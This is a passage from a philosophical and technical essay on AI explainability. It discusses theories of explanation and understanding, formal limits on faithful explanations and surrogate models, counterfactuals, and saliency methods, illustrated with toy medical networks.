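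That observation points to a mistake in Prasetya's objection, which relies on counting premises. Michael Friedman's earlier version of the theory aimed to minimise the number of premises, but Kitcher deliberately chose to count patterns instead. Every mammogram goes through the same derivation with different pixel values, so by Kitcher's count the classifier supplies one pattern, though a very long one. If the weights are also left blank, to be filled in from each network's file, one pattern covers every ResNet-18. Newtonian mechanics works in much the same way, with a fixed pattern and masses that change from case to case.

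Kitcher's account probably does not make the classifier unexplainable, because Kitcher's stated aim is to reduce the number of *types* of brute fact, and the classifier's 11 million unexplained weights are all of one type. Some readers will still feel that Kitcher can't have had so many in mind, since a planet needs only a handful of numbers. The account does, however, make explanation depend on more than validity. Prasetya suggests asking "in what sense are AI systems explainable?" instead of "are AI systems explainable?", and Erasmus and Brunet agree.

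### How short a faithful explanation can be

In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar expects that models will get harder to explain as they grow, perhaps intractably so. This is a forecast, but some recent papers offer proofs.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four things can't all hold at once: the task is complex, the AI system performs well, its explanation is completely faithful, and the explanation is "interpretable", meaning that a person can take it in. They prove a lower bound on the explanation's length. They don't try to define "interpretable", and rely only on the fact that nobody can take in an explanation that is too long.

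For an input x and a correct output y, the inequality is:

−log Q(y|x) + L·|e| + 2·log(L·|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

- Q(y|x) is the probability that the system gives to y. The term −log Q(y|x) is the log-perplexity, which is low when the system performs well. With logarithms to base 2, a system that gives the correct output a probability of one quarter has a log-perplexity of 2 bits.
- |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, and L is the number of bits needed to encode a character, which is 7 for plain English characters.
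- C(y|x) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces y when given x.
- c is a constant that doesn't depend on the AI system, the input or the output.

An explanation counts as completely faithful here if a fixed computer program can read it and calculate the system's probability for every possible output to any desired precision.

The inequality holds because an explanation like this can be used to describe y. Someone who has the explanation can recover all the probabilities, and then needs only about −log Q(y|x) more bits to specify y, because likely outputs can be given short codes. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces y from x, and no such program can be shorter than C(y|x). The extra logarithm accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends and the code begins.

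Suzuki and Wang don't work through a case, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the correct output has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the system's log-perplexity is 2,000 bits. Ignoring the constant, the explanation has to supply roughly the other 8,000 bits. At 7 bits per character, and allowing for the extra logarithm, that is at least about 1,140 characters, or around 200 words, which a person could read in a minute. By common estimates, ordinary prose carries only one or two bits per character, but even then the explanation might fit on a few pages. The lower bound allows an explanation this short but doesn't guarantee that anyone can write one.

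The bound is uninformative for the density classifier, as another illustrative calculation (not from the paper) shows. Two bits are enough to specify one of the four possible grades, so C(y|x) is at most about 2 bits plus a constant. The explanation then needs to supply at most 2 bits, which is less than a single character. The definition is so weak that a list of the classifier's four probabilities for a mammogram would count as a completely faithful explanation of that output, even though it gives no reason for the grade. Suzuki and Wang note that one could treat the values inside the network as part of the output. The output would then be much longer, and the bound might become informative.

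So the theorem matters mainly for systems with long outputs, such as language models and image generators. Even for these, the minimum length of an explanation for a single case can't be much longer than the output, since a program can always just print the output. A doctor who can read a two-page summary could also read an explanation of about that length. The bound is more of an obstacle to writing a single text that explains a system's behaviour on every input, because that text must be at least about as long as the longest explanation that any one input requires.

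The theorem has two other limits. The first is that the constant depends on the program that reads the explanation. If that program already contained most of the network, a very short explanation could supply the rest, just as a radiologist needs fewer words than a patient. The second is that nobody can calculate the complexity of a real task. Suzuki and Wang admit that if a short program could do the task well, the four conditions would not conflict. They think such a program is unlikely for language, because nothing generated text well before large models did, but they call this a hypothesis.

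The theorem limits what people can understand, not what can be explained. Suzuki and Wang accept that a model's source code and weights are a completely faithful description of its behaviour, but object that people can't read them. Reading day and night at 238 words a minute, a person gets through about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, the density classifier's weights would take about a month to read at 32 bits each, and the 235 billion weights of the hospital language model that Yuksel describes would take over 900 years at 16 bits each. Erasmus and colleagues had made a very similar argument, that the explanation exists but is hard to understand.

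### Simpler models as explanations

Many attempts to explain a network replace it with a surrogate model, a simpler model that behaves in nearly the same way. Rao (2025) proves a "complexity gap theorem" about surrogate models in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. The theorem compares the lengths of the shortest programs that compute the same functions as the network and the surrogate. If the surrogate's program is shorter than the network's by more than a constant, the two models give different outputs for at least one input.

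The proof is by contradiction. If the two models agreed on every input, they would compute the same function, so the shortest program for the simpler model, g, would also compute the network's function, f. K(f) would then be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

For example, in the small network, someone might leave out h2 and offer a simpler rule that flags a patient if 2a + b is more than 4/3. This rule flags the patient with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, as the network does. But it also flags a patient with a = 0.3 and b = 0.9, because 2a + b is 1.5, while the network doesn't, because its score is only 0.15. If patients' measurements were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rule would agree with the network about 94% of the time.

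The theorem is consistent with a figure of 94%, 50% or 99.9999%. It guarantees only one disagreement, which might be on an image that no scanner would produce. For a hospital, the size of the error and the patients it affects matter far more than whether it is exactly zero.

The theorem also compares the simpler model with the *shortest program* for the network's function, which may be far shorter than the network. If a network with a million weights had learned only to report the larger of two numbers, one line of text would explain its behaviour perfectly. A large number of weights therefore doesn't prove that every faithful account must be long. Rao writes that no representation simpler than a model can explain it perfectly, but this is only true if "the model" means the shortest program, which nobody has a general method for finding.

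Rao also proves that explaining a network's behaviour near one input is no harder than explaining its behaviour on all inputs. For a given limit on complexity, the best local explanation is on average at least as accurate as the best global one, if both are judged by their worst error, because a global explanation also applies near every input. In the small network, the formula s = 3a + 1.5b − 1.5 is exactly right for every patient with a at least as large as b and 2a + b at least 1, including the patient with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, but it is wrong for many others.

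Rao's gap theorem limits how faithful a simplification can be, and so limits understanding. It doesn't apply to the deduction from the weights, because that isn't a simplification. Erasmus and colleagues could therefore accept the theorem without giving up any of their claims.

### Whether the valuable abilities are the unexplainable ones

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) defends the much stronger claim that no set of human-readable rules can describe everything a large language model does. Cheng argues that such a set would be equivalent to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that applied if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists. Because expert systems are much weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that whatever makes language models better must be in the part that rules can't capture.

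Cheng's argument uses "expert system" in two senses. The term covers every possible set of readable rules when Cheng equates complete rules with an expert system, but only the systems people have built when Cheng appeals to history. Those systems failed to match language models, but it doesn't follow that every possible set of rules would fail too. A language model running on a computer itself follows exact rules, namely its code and weights. Cheng could correctly answer that nobody can read that many rules, but then the obstacle is again length, and the abilities are explainable but not understandable.

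Cheng anticipates this and thinks that separate if-then rules, however many there are, can't in principle express expert knowledge, because its variables depend on each other continuously. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used a moment before. Yet Newton's equations describe planets that all pull on each other continuously, and those equations fit on a postcard. Cheng also concedes that a thick enough manual could in theory cover all of Cook Ding's cases, which makes the obstacle sound practical after all.

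Even if the argument worked, it would show only that no set of rules captures everything a language model does. Some valuable abilities might still be explainable on their own. For example, researchers might explain how a model retrieves a drug's usual dose without having a complete account of how it writes a discharge summary.

History does support the more modest conclusion that readable rules for these abilities are at least very hard to write by hand. Specialists spent decades trying to write down what they know, and programs built on their rules still fell short. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take the opposite view to Cheng's, proposing that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. Neither view has been proved, and the way to decide between them is to try to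 extract such explanations.

### The cost of finding an explanation

An explanation can exist, and be short enough to read, and still be very hard to find. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, study how much computing it takes to answer three questions about a model's output. They assume that all inputs are yes-or-no features, such as whether a patient has a fever. The questions are:

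- What is the smallest number of features that would have to change to change the output?
- What is the smallest group of features that settles the output, whatever values the others take? Such a group is called a sufficient reason.
- If some features are fixed, how many of the possible inputs that share them get a positive output?

A problem counts as easy here if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. For hard problems, the time needed by every known method grows much faster in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that no better method exists. Barceló and colleagues compare decision diagrams, linear models and neural networks. Decision diagrams, which include decision trees, check one feature after another until they reach an answer. Linear models add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. The neural networks are of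 the same general kind as the small example.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| Counting positive cases | Easy | Hard | Hard |

Suppose a network uses 30 yes-or-no findings, and someone wants to know whether some set of five determines a patient's result regardless of the other 25. There are 142,506 ways to choose five findings out of 30. For each choice, the other 25 findings have about 34 million possible combinations. Checking every case means running the network almost 5 trillion times. With 60 findings, the same method would need about 200 billion trillion runs. Cleverer methods can skip many of these cases, but no known method for networks always avoids this kind of growth.

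These results show that a smallest sufficient reason can be hard to find. One always exists, because the complete set of features is itself a sufficient reason, and at least one sufficient set must be the smallest. The results also describe the worst case, so a particular network may be much easier to analyse.

Barceló and colleagues call one type of model more "interpretable" than another if such questions are easier to answer for it, but they don't claim that this is the right notion. There is reason for caution, because the table shows that finding a smallest sufficient reason is hard even for decision trees, which people usually consider among the most readable models. Someone can follow a tree's path from the top to an answer without knowing the shortest justification for that answer.

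Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, relax the question by asking for a group of features that settles the output with some chosen probability, such as 95%. They accept any group for which removing any features would lower the probability below that level, even if a smaller group exists. Finding such a group for a single output is still hard, but it becomes easy, even for neural networks, if the group only has to reach the chosen probability on average across a fixed dataset.

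The reason is that an extra feature can mislead in a single case. Suppose a network flags a patient who has never smoked. Someone who learns only that the patient has never smoked may become less confident that the network raised a flag, even though it did. Averaged over all patients, though, fixing another feature never lowers the probability, so a program can safely discard features one at a time. In Rao's result, the local account was the easier one, but Rao compares how accurate a short account can be, while Bassan and colleagues compare how hard it is to find one. The global explanation they show is easy to find also won't help a patient who asks about one scan.

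The same difficulty affects the search for circuits, the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows how a simple search can stop too early. Its toy network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and six parts. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of the parts are 1, and this output always equals x2. The first part copies x2, and the second and third both copy x1, so those three together also give x2. Removing any one of them breaks the circuit, so a search that removes one part at a time would stop at these three. But the second and third can be removed together, because the first part gives x2 by itself.

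Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimal circuit. In the weakest, at least one part is indispensable, and the number of checks needed to find such a circuit grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. To make sure that no single part can be removed, their method needs a number of checks that grows with the square of the size. If every weight in the density classifier counted as a part, the first search would take a couple of dozen checks and the second roughly 120 trillion. The second search could still miss the smallest circuit, as it does in the toy network.

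## Understanding an explanation and making it easier to understand

Suppose a complete list of the density classifier's weights explains why it graded a particular mammogram "dense". A radiologist who received the list would have an explanation but wouldn't understand it, because she still couldn't tell what in the image led to the grade, or whether a slightly different image would have got the same one.

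### What understanding requires

Páez quotes an easier case from the philosopher Henk de Regt. A student who is asked why the planet is warming can correctly answer that there is more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but she may only have memorised this. To understand the warming, she also has to grasp how the gas produces it, which requires a theory or model that includes the greenhouse effect.

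Erasmus and colleagues compare three accounts of what such a student lacks. De Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees with the evidence and is internally consistent. He considers a theory intelligible to people who can recognise its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". Michael Strevens defines understanding as grasping a correct scientific explanation, and he treats grasping as a psychological state. For Kareem Khalifa, understanding means grasping a whole network of explanations, and he likens this grasp to scientific knowledge.

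The small network that flags patients passes de Regt's test for most people. Raising a can only increase h1, which adds to the score, and reduce h2, which subtracts from it. Anyone who has noticed this knows, without calculating a score, that a flagged patient will stay flagged if a goes up. This shortcut doesn't work for b, because raising b increases both nodes. Nobody can see how an input affects the result by reading a list of 11 million weights.

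On all three accounts, understanding depends partly on the person, so an explanation can be too complex for someone to understand. Adding steps to a deduction doesn't make it invalid, but it can make it too long for a reader with limited memory and time to follow. Beisbart and Räz cite Paul Humphreys, who calls a computation opaque when it has too many relevant steps for a human to follow in a reasonable time.

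Erasmus and colleagues conclude that people can't understand what they can't explain, but can explain things they don't understand. The first claim is disputed. Beisbart and Räz point out that understanding a whole subject, unlike understanding why one thing happened, may not require an explanation. The second claim matters more here, and it doesn't follow from the first, because someone can believe both that understanding requires explanation and that nothing counts as an explanation unless it produces understanding. The three accounts make it reasonable to separate explanation from understanding, but they don't refute the view that an explanation must produce understanding.

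### Turning one explanation into another

The obvious remedy for an explanation that nobody can follow is to turn it into one that somebody can. Erasmus and colleagues call this interpretation, and they classify interpretations in three ways.

The first classification is by how much of the explanation changes. A *total* interpretation changes the thing to be explained, the statements that explain it and the reasoning that connects them. Suppose an explanation mentions a variable v throughout, and someone works out that v measures how white the tissue looks on the X-ray. Replacing v everywhere gives a new explanation about white tissue. A *partial* interpretation keeps some of these unchanged, usually the thing to be explained. For the patient with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, one sentence can replace the nine-line deduction and still explain the same flag: a is larger than b, so the score is 3a +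 1.5b − 1.5 = 0.9, which is above 0.5.

The second classification is by scope. One explanation is *local* relative to another if it explains a subset of what the other explains. Newton's law of gravitation, together with the planets' masses and distances, explains the force between every pair of planets. A version restricted to pairs that include the Earth is local relative to the full explanation. Similarly, an explanation of the density classifier's grades at one hospital is local relative to an explanation of all its grades, but *global* relative to an explanation of its grade for one mammogram there.

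Páez objects that the four models of explanation cover only single events, which rules out a global account of a whole network. One reply, suggested by the definition, is to treat a global account as an explanation of many single outputs. That seems good enough for the small network, where the same few equations produce every output.

A local explanation can be exactly right and still mislead people who apply it elsewhere. Near the patient with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the small network's score equals 3a + 1.5b − 1.5. Near another patient, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, the second node is active and the score equals 4a + 0.5b − 1.5. The weight of a is twice that of b in the first formula and eight times that of b in the second.

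The second patient's true score is −0.25, well short of a flag. Raising b from 0.9 to its maximum of 1 would bring the score only to −0.2, and the network would flag this patient only if the value of a increased to about 0.39. Someone who used the first formula would get a score of 0.45 and wrongly conclude that raising b to just over 0.93 would trigger a flag.

The third classification is by how closely the new explanation matches the old. An *approximative* interpretation replaces the network's function with a simpler one that gives similar outputs by some measure, such as the average squared difference. Widely used tools such as LIME and SHAP combine approximation with locality. An *isomorphic* interpretation puts the same content in another form and loses nothing. The small network has an interpretation that comes close to this. It flags a patient exactly when both of these hold:

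- 6a + 3b is more than 4
- 8a + b is more than 4

These conditions follow from the two formulas above. When the first node is active, the score is the smaller of the two formulas' results, and when that node is inactive, the score can't be above zero. The conditions are right for every possible patient, and a nurse could check them on paper. They don't give the score, so they match the network's flags but not its whole calculation.

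Erasmus and colleagues point out that a person who understands something in one form won't necessarily understand it in an equivalent form. For example, someone can understand an English sentence but be baffled by a perfect translation of it. Rewriting can therefore help, because something baffling may have an equivalent form that the person finds familiar.

However, exact rewriting is impractical for large networks of this kind. Each node in the middle layer can be active or inactive, so two nodes allow up to four formulas. With thirty nodes and at least thirty inputs, there can be more than a billion.

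### What would have changed the output

People often want to know what would have had to be different for a system to return a different score. Páez quotes a standard format for such answers from Wachter and colleagues. An answer in this format states which values of certain variables led to the score, and which other values would have led to a different score if everything else had stayed constant. For the patient with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the flag disappears once a falls to about 0.467, if b stays fixed.

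Other answers are also true. If a stays fixed, the flag disappears once b falls to about 0.133. If both can change, the shortest move that removes the flag, by ordinary distance, is to about a = 0.493 and b = 0.347. A program that gives a single answer has to use some measure of closeness, and Páez sees no principled way to choose that measure.

He also objects that many of these methods treat the inputs as causally independent. Suppose the only drug that lowers a raises b by the same amount. A doctor who used it to lower a to 0.467 would raise b to 0.533, leaving the score at about 0.63, still above the threshold. The flag would disappear only when a reached about 0.429. So the original answer was poor advice for treating the patient, even though it described the network correctly.

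Páez's deeper complaint is that counterfactuals tell people how to change the output but not why it changes. He cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which people who saw only counterfactuals did no better than people who saw no explanation, either at naming the decisive factor in a piece of advice or at predicting the system's advice in new situations. People who saw rules did better at naming the factor but not at predicting the advice.

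Single counterfactuals probably give readers too little to generalise from. "The flag disappears below 0.467" is a fact about one patient, but readers can derive that fact and many others from the formula 3a + 1.5b − 1.5, at least for patients whose a is greater than b.

### Distilling a network into a tree

A more ambitious approach, distillation, produces a surrogate model for the whole network. Engineers run the network on many inputs and train a simpler model to reproduce its outputs. They can generate as many training examples as they like because the network labels each input.

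Erasmus and colleagues explain that linear models are usually too rigid to imitate an entire network, so engineers who want a global surrogate tend to use decision trees. With enough questions of the form "is *a* above 0.5?", a tree can match a network as closely as anyone wants. Small trees are easy to read, but Erasmus and colleagues, citing Frosst and Hinton, report that distilling a useful network tends to produce a very large tree.

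To show why with the small network, we assume patients' measurements are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A tree with one question, "is a above 0.4375?", matches the network's decision for about 93% of patients. A tree needs 13 questions to match it for 99% of patients, and about 130 for 99.9%.

The reason is geometric. If we plot a against b, the border between flagged and unflagged patients consists of two slanted lines. Each question in the tree compares one measurement with one fixed number, so it can produce only horizontal or vertical borders. The tree therefore has to approximate each slanted line with a staircase, and making the error ten times smaller takes ten times as many steps. With three measurements that all matter, the same improvement would take roughly a hundred times as many, and a mammogram has far more than three inputs.

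Even the tree with 130 questions could be arranged so that each patient needs only about eight of them. That is short enough to read, but the answers would contain odd thresholds that come from the staircase and don't correspond to anything in the network. A short path through a large tree can therefore look more informative than it is.

Engineers can also limit the size of the tree and accept more errors. This brings back a trade-off, but between how closely a surrogate matches the network and how easily people can follow it. The network's own accuracy doesn't change.

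Trees and linear models are also not obviously easier to understand in the first place. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. Erasmus and colleagues agree that this claim often has little support, though they cite some studies in which people coped well with short rule lists and linear models. Their own theory can't settle the matter because, they say, anyone who uses it must first decide which features of an explanation make it understandable.

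### Questions, audiences and purposes

Pragmatic theories of explanation start with the person asking. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and holds that such a question always has a contrast, even if it is unstated. "Why did the classifier grade this mammogram dense?" might mean "why dense and not heterogeneous?", and then the answer concerns what led to one grade instead of the neighbouring one. It might also mean "why this year's image and not last year's?", and then the answer concerns what changed between the images. A list of weights and pixel values is relevant to both questions but does not directly answer either.

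Others put more emphasis on the audience. Zednik holds that people in different roles need answers to different questions. According to *Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022), he argues that a system's operators need to know what it does, meaning how it maps inputs to outputs, while the people it makes decisions about need to know why its outputs are appropriate.

Nyrup and Robinson define explainability relative to an audience and a purpose. A system is explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give them information that lets them draw the inferences they need for that purpose. This is much closer to what "understandable" means in this report than to what "explainable" means. For example, when a classifier grades an image as "dense", a developer may need to predict whether it will make the same mistake on images from a new scanner. A radiologist may need to decide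 how much weight to give the grade when her own reading differs. A patient may need to decide whether to have another scan. A record of the values at every layer could help the developer but would be useless to the patient.

Their main example is a model that researchers at a military hospital in Beijing built to predict whether patients with brain injuries would regain consciousness within 12 months. It was 88% accurate on patients outside its training data, including some from another hospital. Eight patients recovered after doctors had given them scores low enough for their families to legally withdraw life support. The model had predicted recovery for seven of them.

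This model is about as readable as a model can be. It is a linear function of nine inputs, such as the patient's age and the activity in named brain areas. Nyrup and Robinson judge it explainable enough for neuroscientists, who can easily compare its inputs with earlier findings. But they think it falls short for two other purposes:

- **Deciding whether to use the model at a new hospital.** Depression, antidepressants and childhood poverty can all affect activity in one of the brain networks the model relies on. If these are more common among the new hospital's patients, the predictions may fail, and neuroscience can't yet say whether they will.
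- **Combining the prediction with other evidence.** Suppose a blood test for some enzyme also points to recovery. If the same brain activity produces the enzyme, the test adds little to the prediction. If a separate process produces it, the test adds a lot. The model's nine weights don't settle which is the case.

I find this the most useful result in the pragmatic literature, because it shows that a person can follow every step of a model and still not know what to do with its output. The doctors in this case lack knowledge about brains. Grote takes a similar view in *The Allure of Simplicity*, where he holds that opacity in medical models is a problem to the extent that it threatens the models' performance on new patients or the decisions that clinicians and machines make together.

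If an explanation only has to serve a purpose, almost anything might qualify. Nyrup and Robinson consider a version of this objection, which Kitcher and Salmon raised against van Fraassen. Suppose a model predicts that a coma patient won't recover, and the relatives, who believe in astrology, want only a coherent story about what happened. An account based on the positions of the stars would be a good explanation by Nyrup and Robinson's definition. They accept this, but reply that relatives and doctors almost always want the story to be true as well, and that giving people nothing but a comforting story would be manipulative.

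Under this reply, the definition of explanation doesn't require truth, though people's purposes may. In medicine this makes little practical difference, because falsehood serves hardly any medical purpose well. But nobody can use the definition to rule out a bad explanation without first arguing about what the explanation is for.

### Understanding the disease

A network that predicts a disease might also help scientists understand the disease. Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that they often don't need to understand the network first. On this view, the main limit on understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models.

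Sullivan starts with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of counter sit on a grid, and a counter moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are its own kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated. Schelling used coins on a checkerboard and others have used computers, but people learn the same thing about segregation either way. The model shows that mild preferences *could* segregate a city. To learn whether they *did*, researchers need evidence about why real people move, which the model can't provide.

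The same reasoning applies to Deep Patient, a neural network that researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained on the records of about 700,000 patients. When tested on 76,214 patients and 78 medical problems, it was more accurate than competing methods, including for schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. One of its makers said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". Sullivan replies that they know enough to show that past records *can* predict schizophrenia. Knowing more about the weights wouldn't show this any better. To explain why certain entries in a record precede the disease, researchers would need evidence from outside the network.

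De Regt and Dieks take nearly the opposite view. According to Beisbart and Räz, they require understanding to rest on intelligible means. On their view, an opaque model might correctly identify a tumour as cancerous without improving anyone's scientific understanding of tumours.

Sullivan seems right that a fully transparent model can leave a disease mysterious, and the coma model is a good example. But it's hard to see how researchers would look for the missing evidence without knowing what the network responds to. If Deep Patient relied on how often a patient visited a certain clinic, biologists who didn't know this could spend years investigating the wrong thing. Sullivan partly concedes the point, accepting that a model offers little understanding when people know only its inputs and outputs, and relying on indirect tests to rule out misleading cues. So researchers need to know roughly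 what the network responds to, though not every weight.

### Reasons that justify a decision

A patient who asks why a hospital's algorithm put her low on a waiting list may want to know whether the decision was fair, not how the algorithm works. Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people usually want it to achieve another aim, such as justification or avoiding discrimination. Krishnan recommends pursuing those aims directly where possible. For example, a hospital could check for discrimination by comparing error rates between groups of patients, without interpreting the algorithm.

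Krishnan also separates the cause of an output from the reason for it, and compares being given the cause to asking someone why they gave an answer and hearing "how their neurons are firing" (quoted in Pedeferri's 2021 summary of *Against Interpretability*). Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability. Beisbart and Räz think interpretability may be worth having for the same reason as money. People want money for the sake of other things, but it serves so many ends that it makes sense to pursue it in general. The comparison is a good one because a hospital can check for discrimination only between groups it has thought of, while seeing what a network responds to might reveal a problem that nobody had thought to check.

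Zerilli (2022) argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that ordinary reasons are usually enough for judging a decision. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that decided the vote, not what happened in the councillors' brains. Zerilli uses Daniel Dennett's idea of treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals, provided this helps to predict its behaviour. For example, one well-known classifier separated wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture. Saying that it "believes" snow indicates a wolf is enough to show that its decision was unjustified, because snow is not a feature of wolves.

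On this account, a reason has to be short and has to predict the system's outputs about as well as people's stated reasons predict their decisions. It doesn't have to describe the actual calculation. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly notes that human experts often decide well and then give partly rationalised explanations. But people's willingness to tolerate this in experts doesn't show that it is harmless, and hospitals also check experts through examinations, supervision and years of results.

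Zerilli accepts that reasons are sometimes not enough. In one case, a system found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, probably because doctors treated them more aggressively. Someone who knew only that the system associated asthma with recovery could not tell what to make of its recommendations.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, go further and argue that a reliable system can deserve trust if people can justify using it, even if no one can explain it. They distinguish motivating reasons, which led to a decision, from normative reasons, which show that it was a good one. An explanation requires motivating reasons, which they think the usual tools for explaining a network after the fact don't provide. Justification requires only normative reasons, so whether people can justify using a network to help distribute donated organs depends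 on whether the resulting distribution is morally acceptable.

They also argue that understanding isn't enough for trust. They imagine a simple, transparent and otherwise fair system for allocating organs that lowers a patient's chances for driving a red sports car. People who understood this system would indeed trust it less, but that seems to count in favour of understanding, because seeing the rule would give them a good reason for their distrust. In an opaque system, the same rule might affect so few patients that nobody would notice it in the overall distribution. Justification may not require an explanation in principle, but without one a hospital could easily think a system justified when it isn't.

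### Whether a false account can give understanding

Zerilli accepts an explanation that cites a factor the system never uses, if it predicts the outputs well. An approximate tree raises a similar problem for Erasmus and colleagues, who hold both that an explanation must be true and that an approximative interpretation produces an explanation. The one-question tree gives the wrong result for about 7% of patients, so it is false as a description of what the small network does. Páez makes this objection and concludes that surrogate models can't be explanations in Erasmus and colleagues' sense.

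They could avoid the error by giving a local account instead of a global one. The claim that the network flags exactly those patients for whom 2a + b is more than 4/3 is false for patients in general, but true for those with a at least as large as b. For a large network, however, it may be very hard to say exactly which inputs a surrogate is right about.

The alternative is to accept that false accounts can provide understanding, as many in science do. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. This is untrue of every real gas, but the law still helps people understand why a sealed can may burst in a fire. Catherine Elgin calls such models "true enough". Angela Potochnik holds that a model can resemble its target in function, and Will Fleisher has defended simplified models of AI systems as idealisations of this kind. Páez follows Elgin and Potochnik, and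 drops the requirement of truth.

Páez instead judges understanding by successful use. In his view, people understand a system to the extent that they can predict what it will do, say what would have happened in other circumstances, fix it or improve it. He takes much of this from Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, although they still require the inferences to be correct. This approach lets researchers test understanding without having to guess what someone is thinking.

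The comparison with gases also shows that people who use a simplification need to know when it fails. Physicists know that the ideal gas law works well at low pressures and fails when a gas is close to becoming liquid. The rule that ignores the small network's second node, "flag if 2a + b is more than 4/3", is a good idealisation for someone who knows that it can fail when b is larger than a. Someone who doesn't know this will be wrong about nearly 12% of the patients with b above a. If all the practice cases had a above b, that person would get a perfect score and not discover the weakness.

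An explanation can also predict a network's outputs correctly but be wrong about what they depend on. Suppose that in one hospital a third measurement, c, always equals a. An explanation that gives the network's equations correctly, but with c in place of a, would predict its outputs perfectly at that hospital. Changing c alone would not change the output, because the network never receives c. At another hospital, where a and c differ, the explanation's predictions would go wrong too.

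A simple explanation has therefore failed if people who rely on it wrongly predict the model's outputs for patients they are likely to see, or misjudge which changes would alter those outputs. Checking this requires testing the explanation with real users on cases chosen to expose errors caused by the simplification. In a 2021 survey cited by Páez, Keane and colleagues found that only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations had tested them on users.

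## What attribution maps show about a medical image classifier

In medical imaging, the most common simplified explanation of a network is a heat map over the scan, also called a saliency map. An attribution method scores how much each pixel or region contributed to the output, and software turns the scores into colours. The hope is that a radiologist who sees the colours fall on a shoulder instead of a lung will know to distrust the output.

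The common attribution methods calculate quite different things. We can see this in the small network, using the patient with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4. From here on, "score" means the value an attribution method gives to an input, and "output" means the network's own result, which is s = 0.9 for this patient.

### How the methods produce their scores

The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. Near this patient, s = 3a + 1.5b − 1.5, so the gradient is 3 for a and 1.5 for b. For an image, a program calculates a gradient for each pixel and displays the results as a map. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* credits these maps to Simonyan and colleagues, and warns that they don't distinguish pixels that support a category from pixels that count against it. The distinction is lost when the display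 drops the signs. For a patient with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the gradient is 1 for a and −1 for b, and both would get the same colour.

Gradients also measure only the effect of tiny changes. For a patient with a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, the gradient is zero for both inputs, although a large rise in a would trigger a flag. Integrated Gradients addresses this by comparing the real input with a baseline that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the real input, then multiplies each input's average by how far that input has moved. For a patient with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 and a baseline of (0, 0), the gradient is zero for the first 62.5% of the line, then 3 for a and 1.5 for b. The attribution is therefore 0.6 × 0.375 × 3 = 0.675 for a and 0.4 × 0.375 × 1.5 = 0.225 for b. These add up to 0.9, the difference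 between the patient's output and the baseline's.

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer produces a stack of coarse grids, called channels, one for each pattern that it has learned to match. In a chest X-ray network that Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained and tested, there are 1,024 channels of 10 by 10 cells, with one cell for each block of 32 by 32 pixels. Grad-CAM has three steps:

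1. For each channel, calculate how much the category's output would rise if the channel's values rose slightly. The average over all cells is the channel's weight.
2. Multiply each channel by its weight and add up the channels, cell by cell.
3. Replace negative totals with zero and stretch the grid to the size of the image.

Suppose there are only two channels, each with four cells. The first has a 4 in the top left cell and a weight of 1. The second has a 2 in both bottom cells and a weight of −0.5. The weighted totals are 4, 0, −1 and −1. Grad-CAM colours only the 4, so the map shows the evidence for the category but not the evidence against it.

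Many networks, including the standard ResNet-18, which is the density classifier's design, end by averaging each channel and taking a weighted sum. The average of the four totals (0.5 here) then equals the category's output, apart from a constant. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that such a map only shows how the evidence already summed in the output is distributed across the image, so it can't serve as an independent check on that output.

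LIME needs no access to the network's internal workings. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Classification of Lymph Node Metastases* describes how it works on tissue images. A program divides the image into regions, makes many copies with some regions blanked out, and runs the network on every copy. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the network's output from which regions are present, and uses each region's coefficient as its score.

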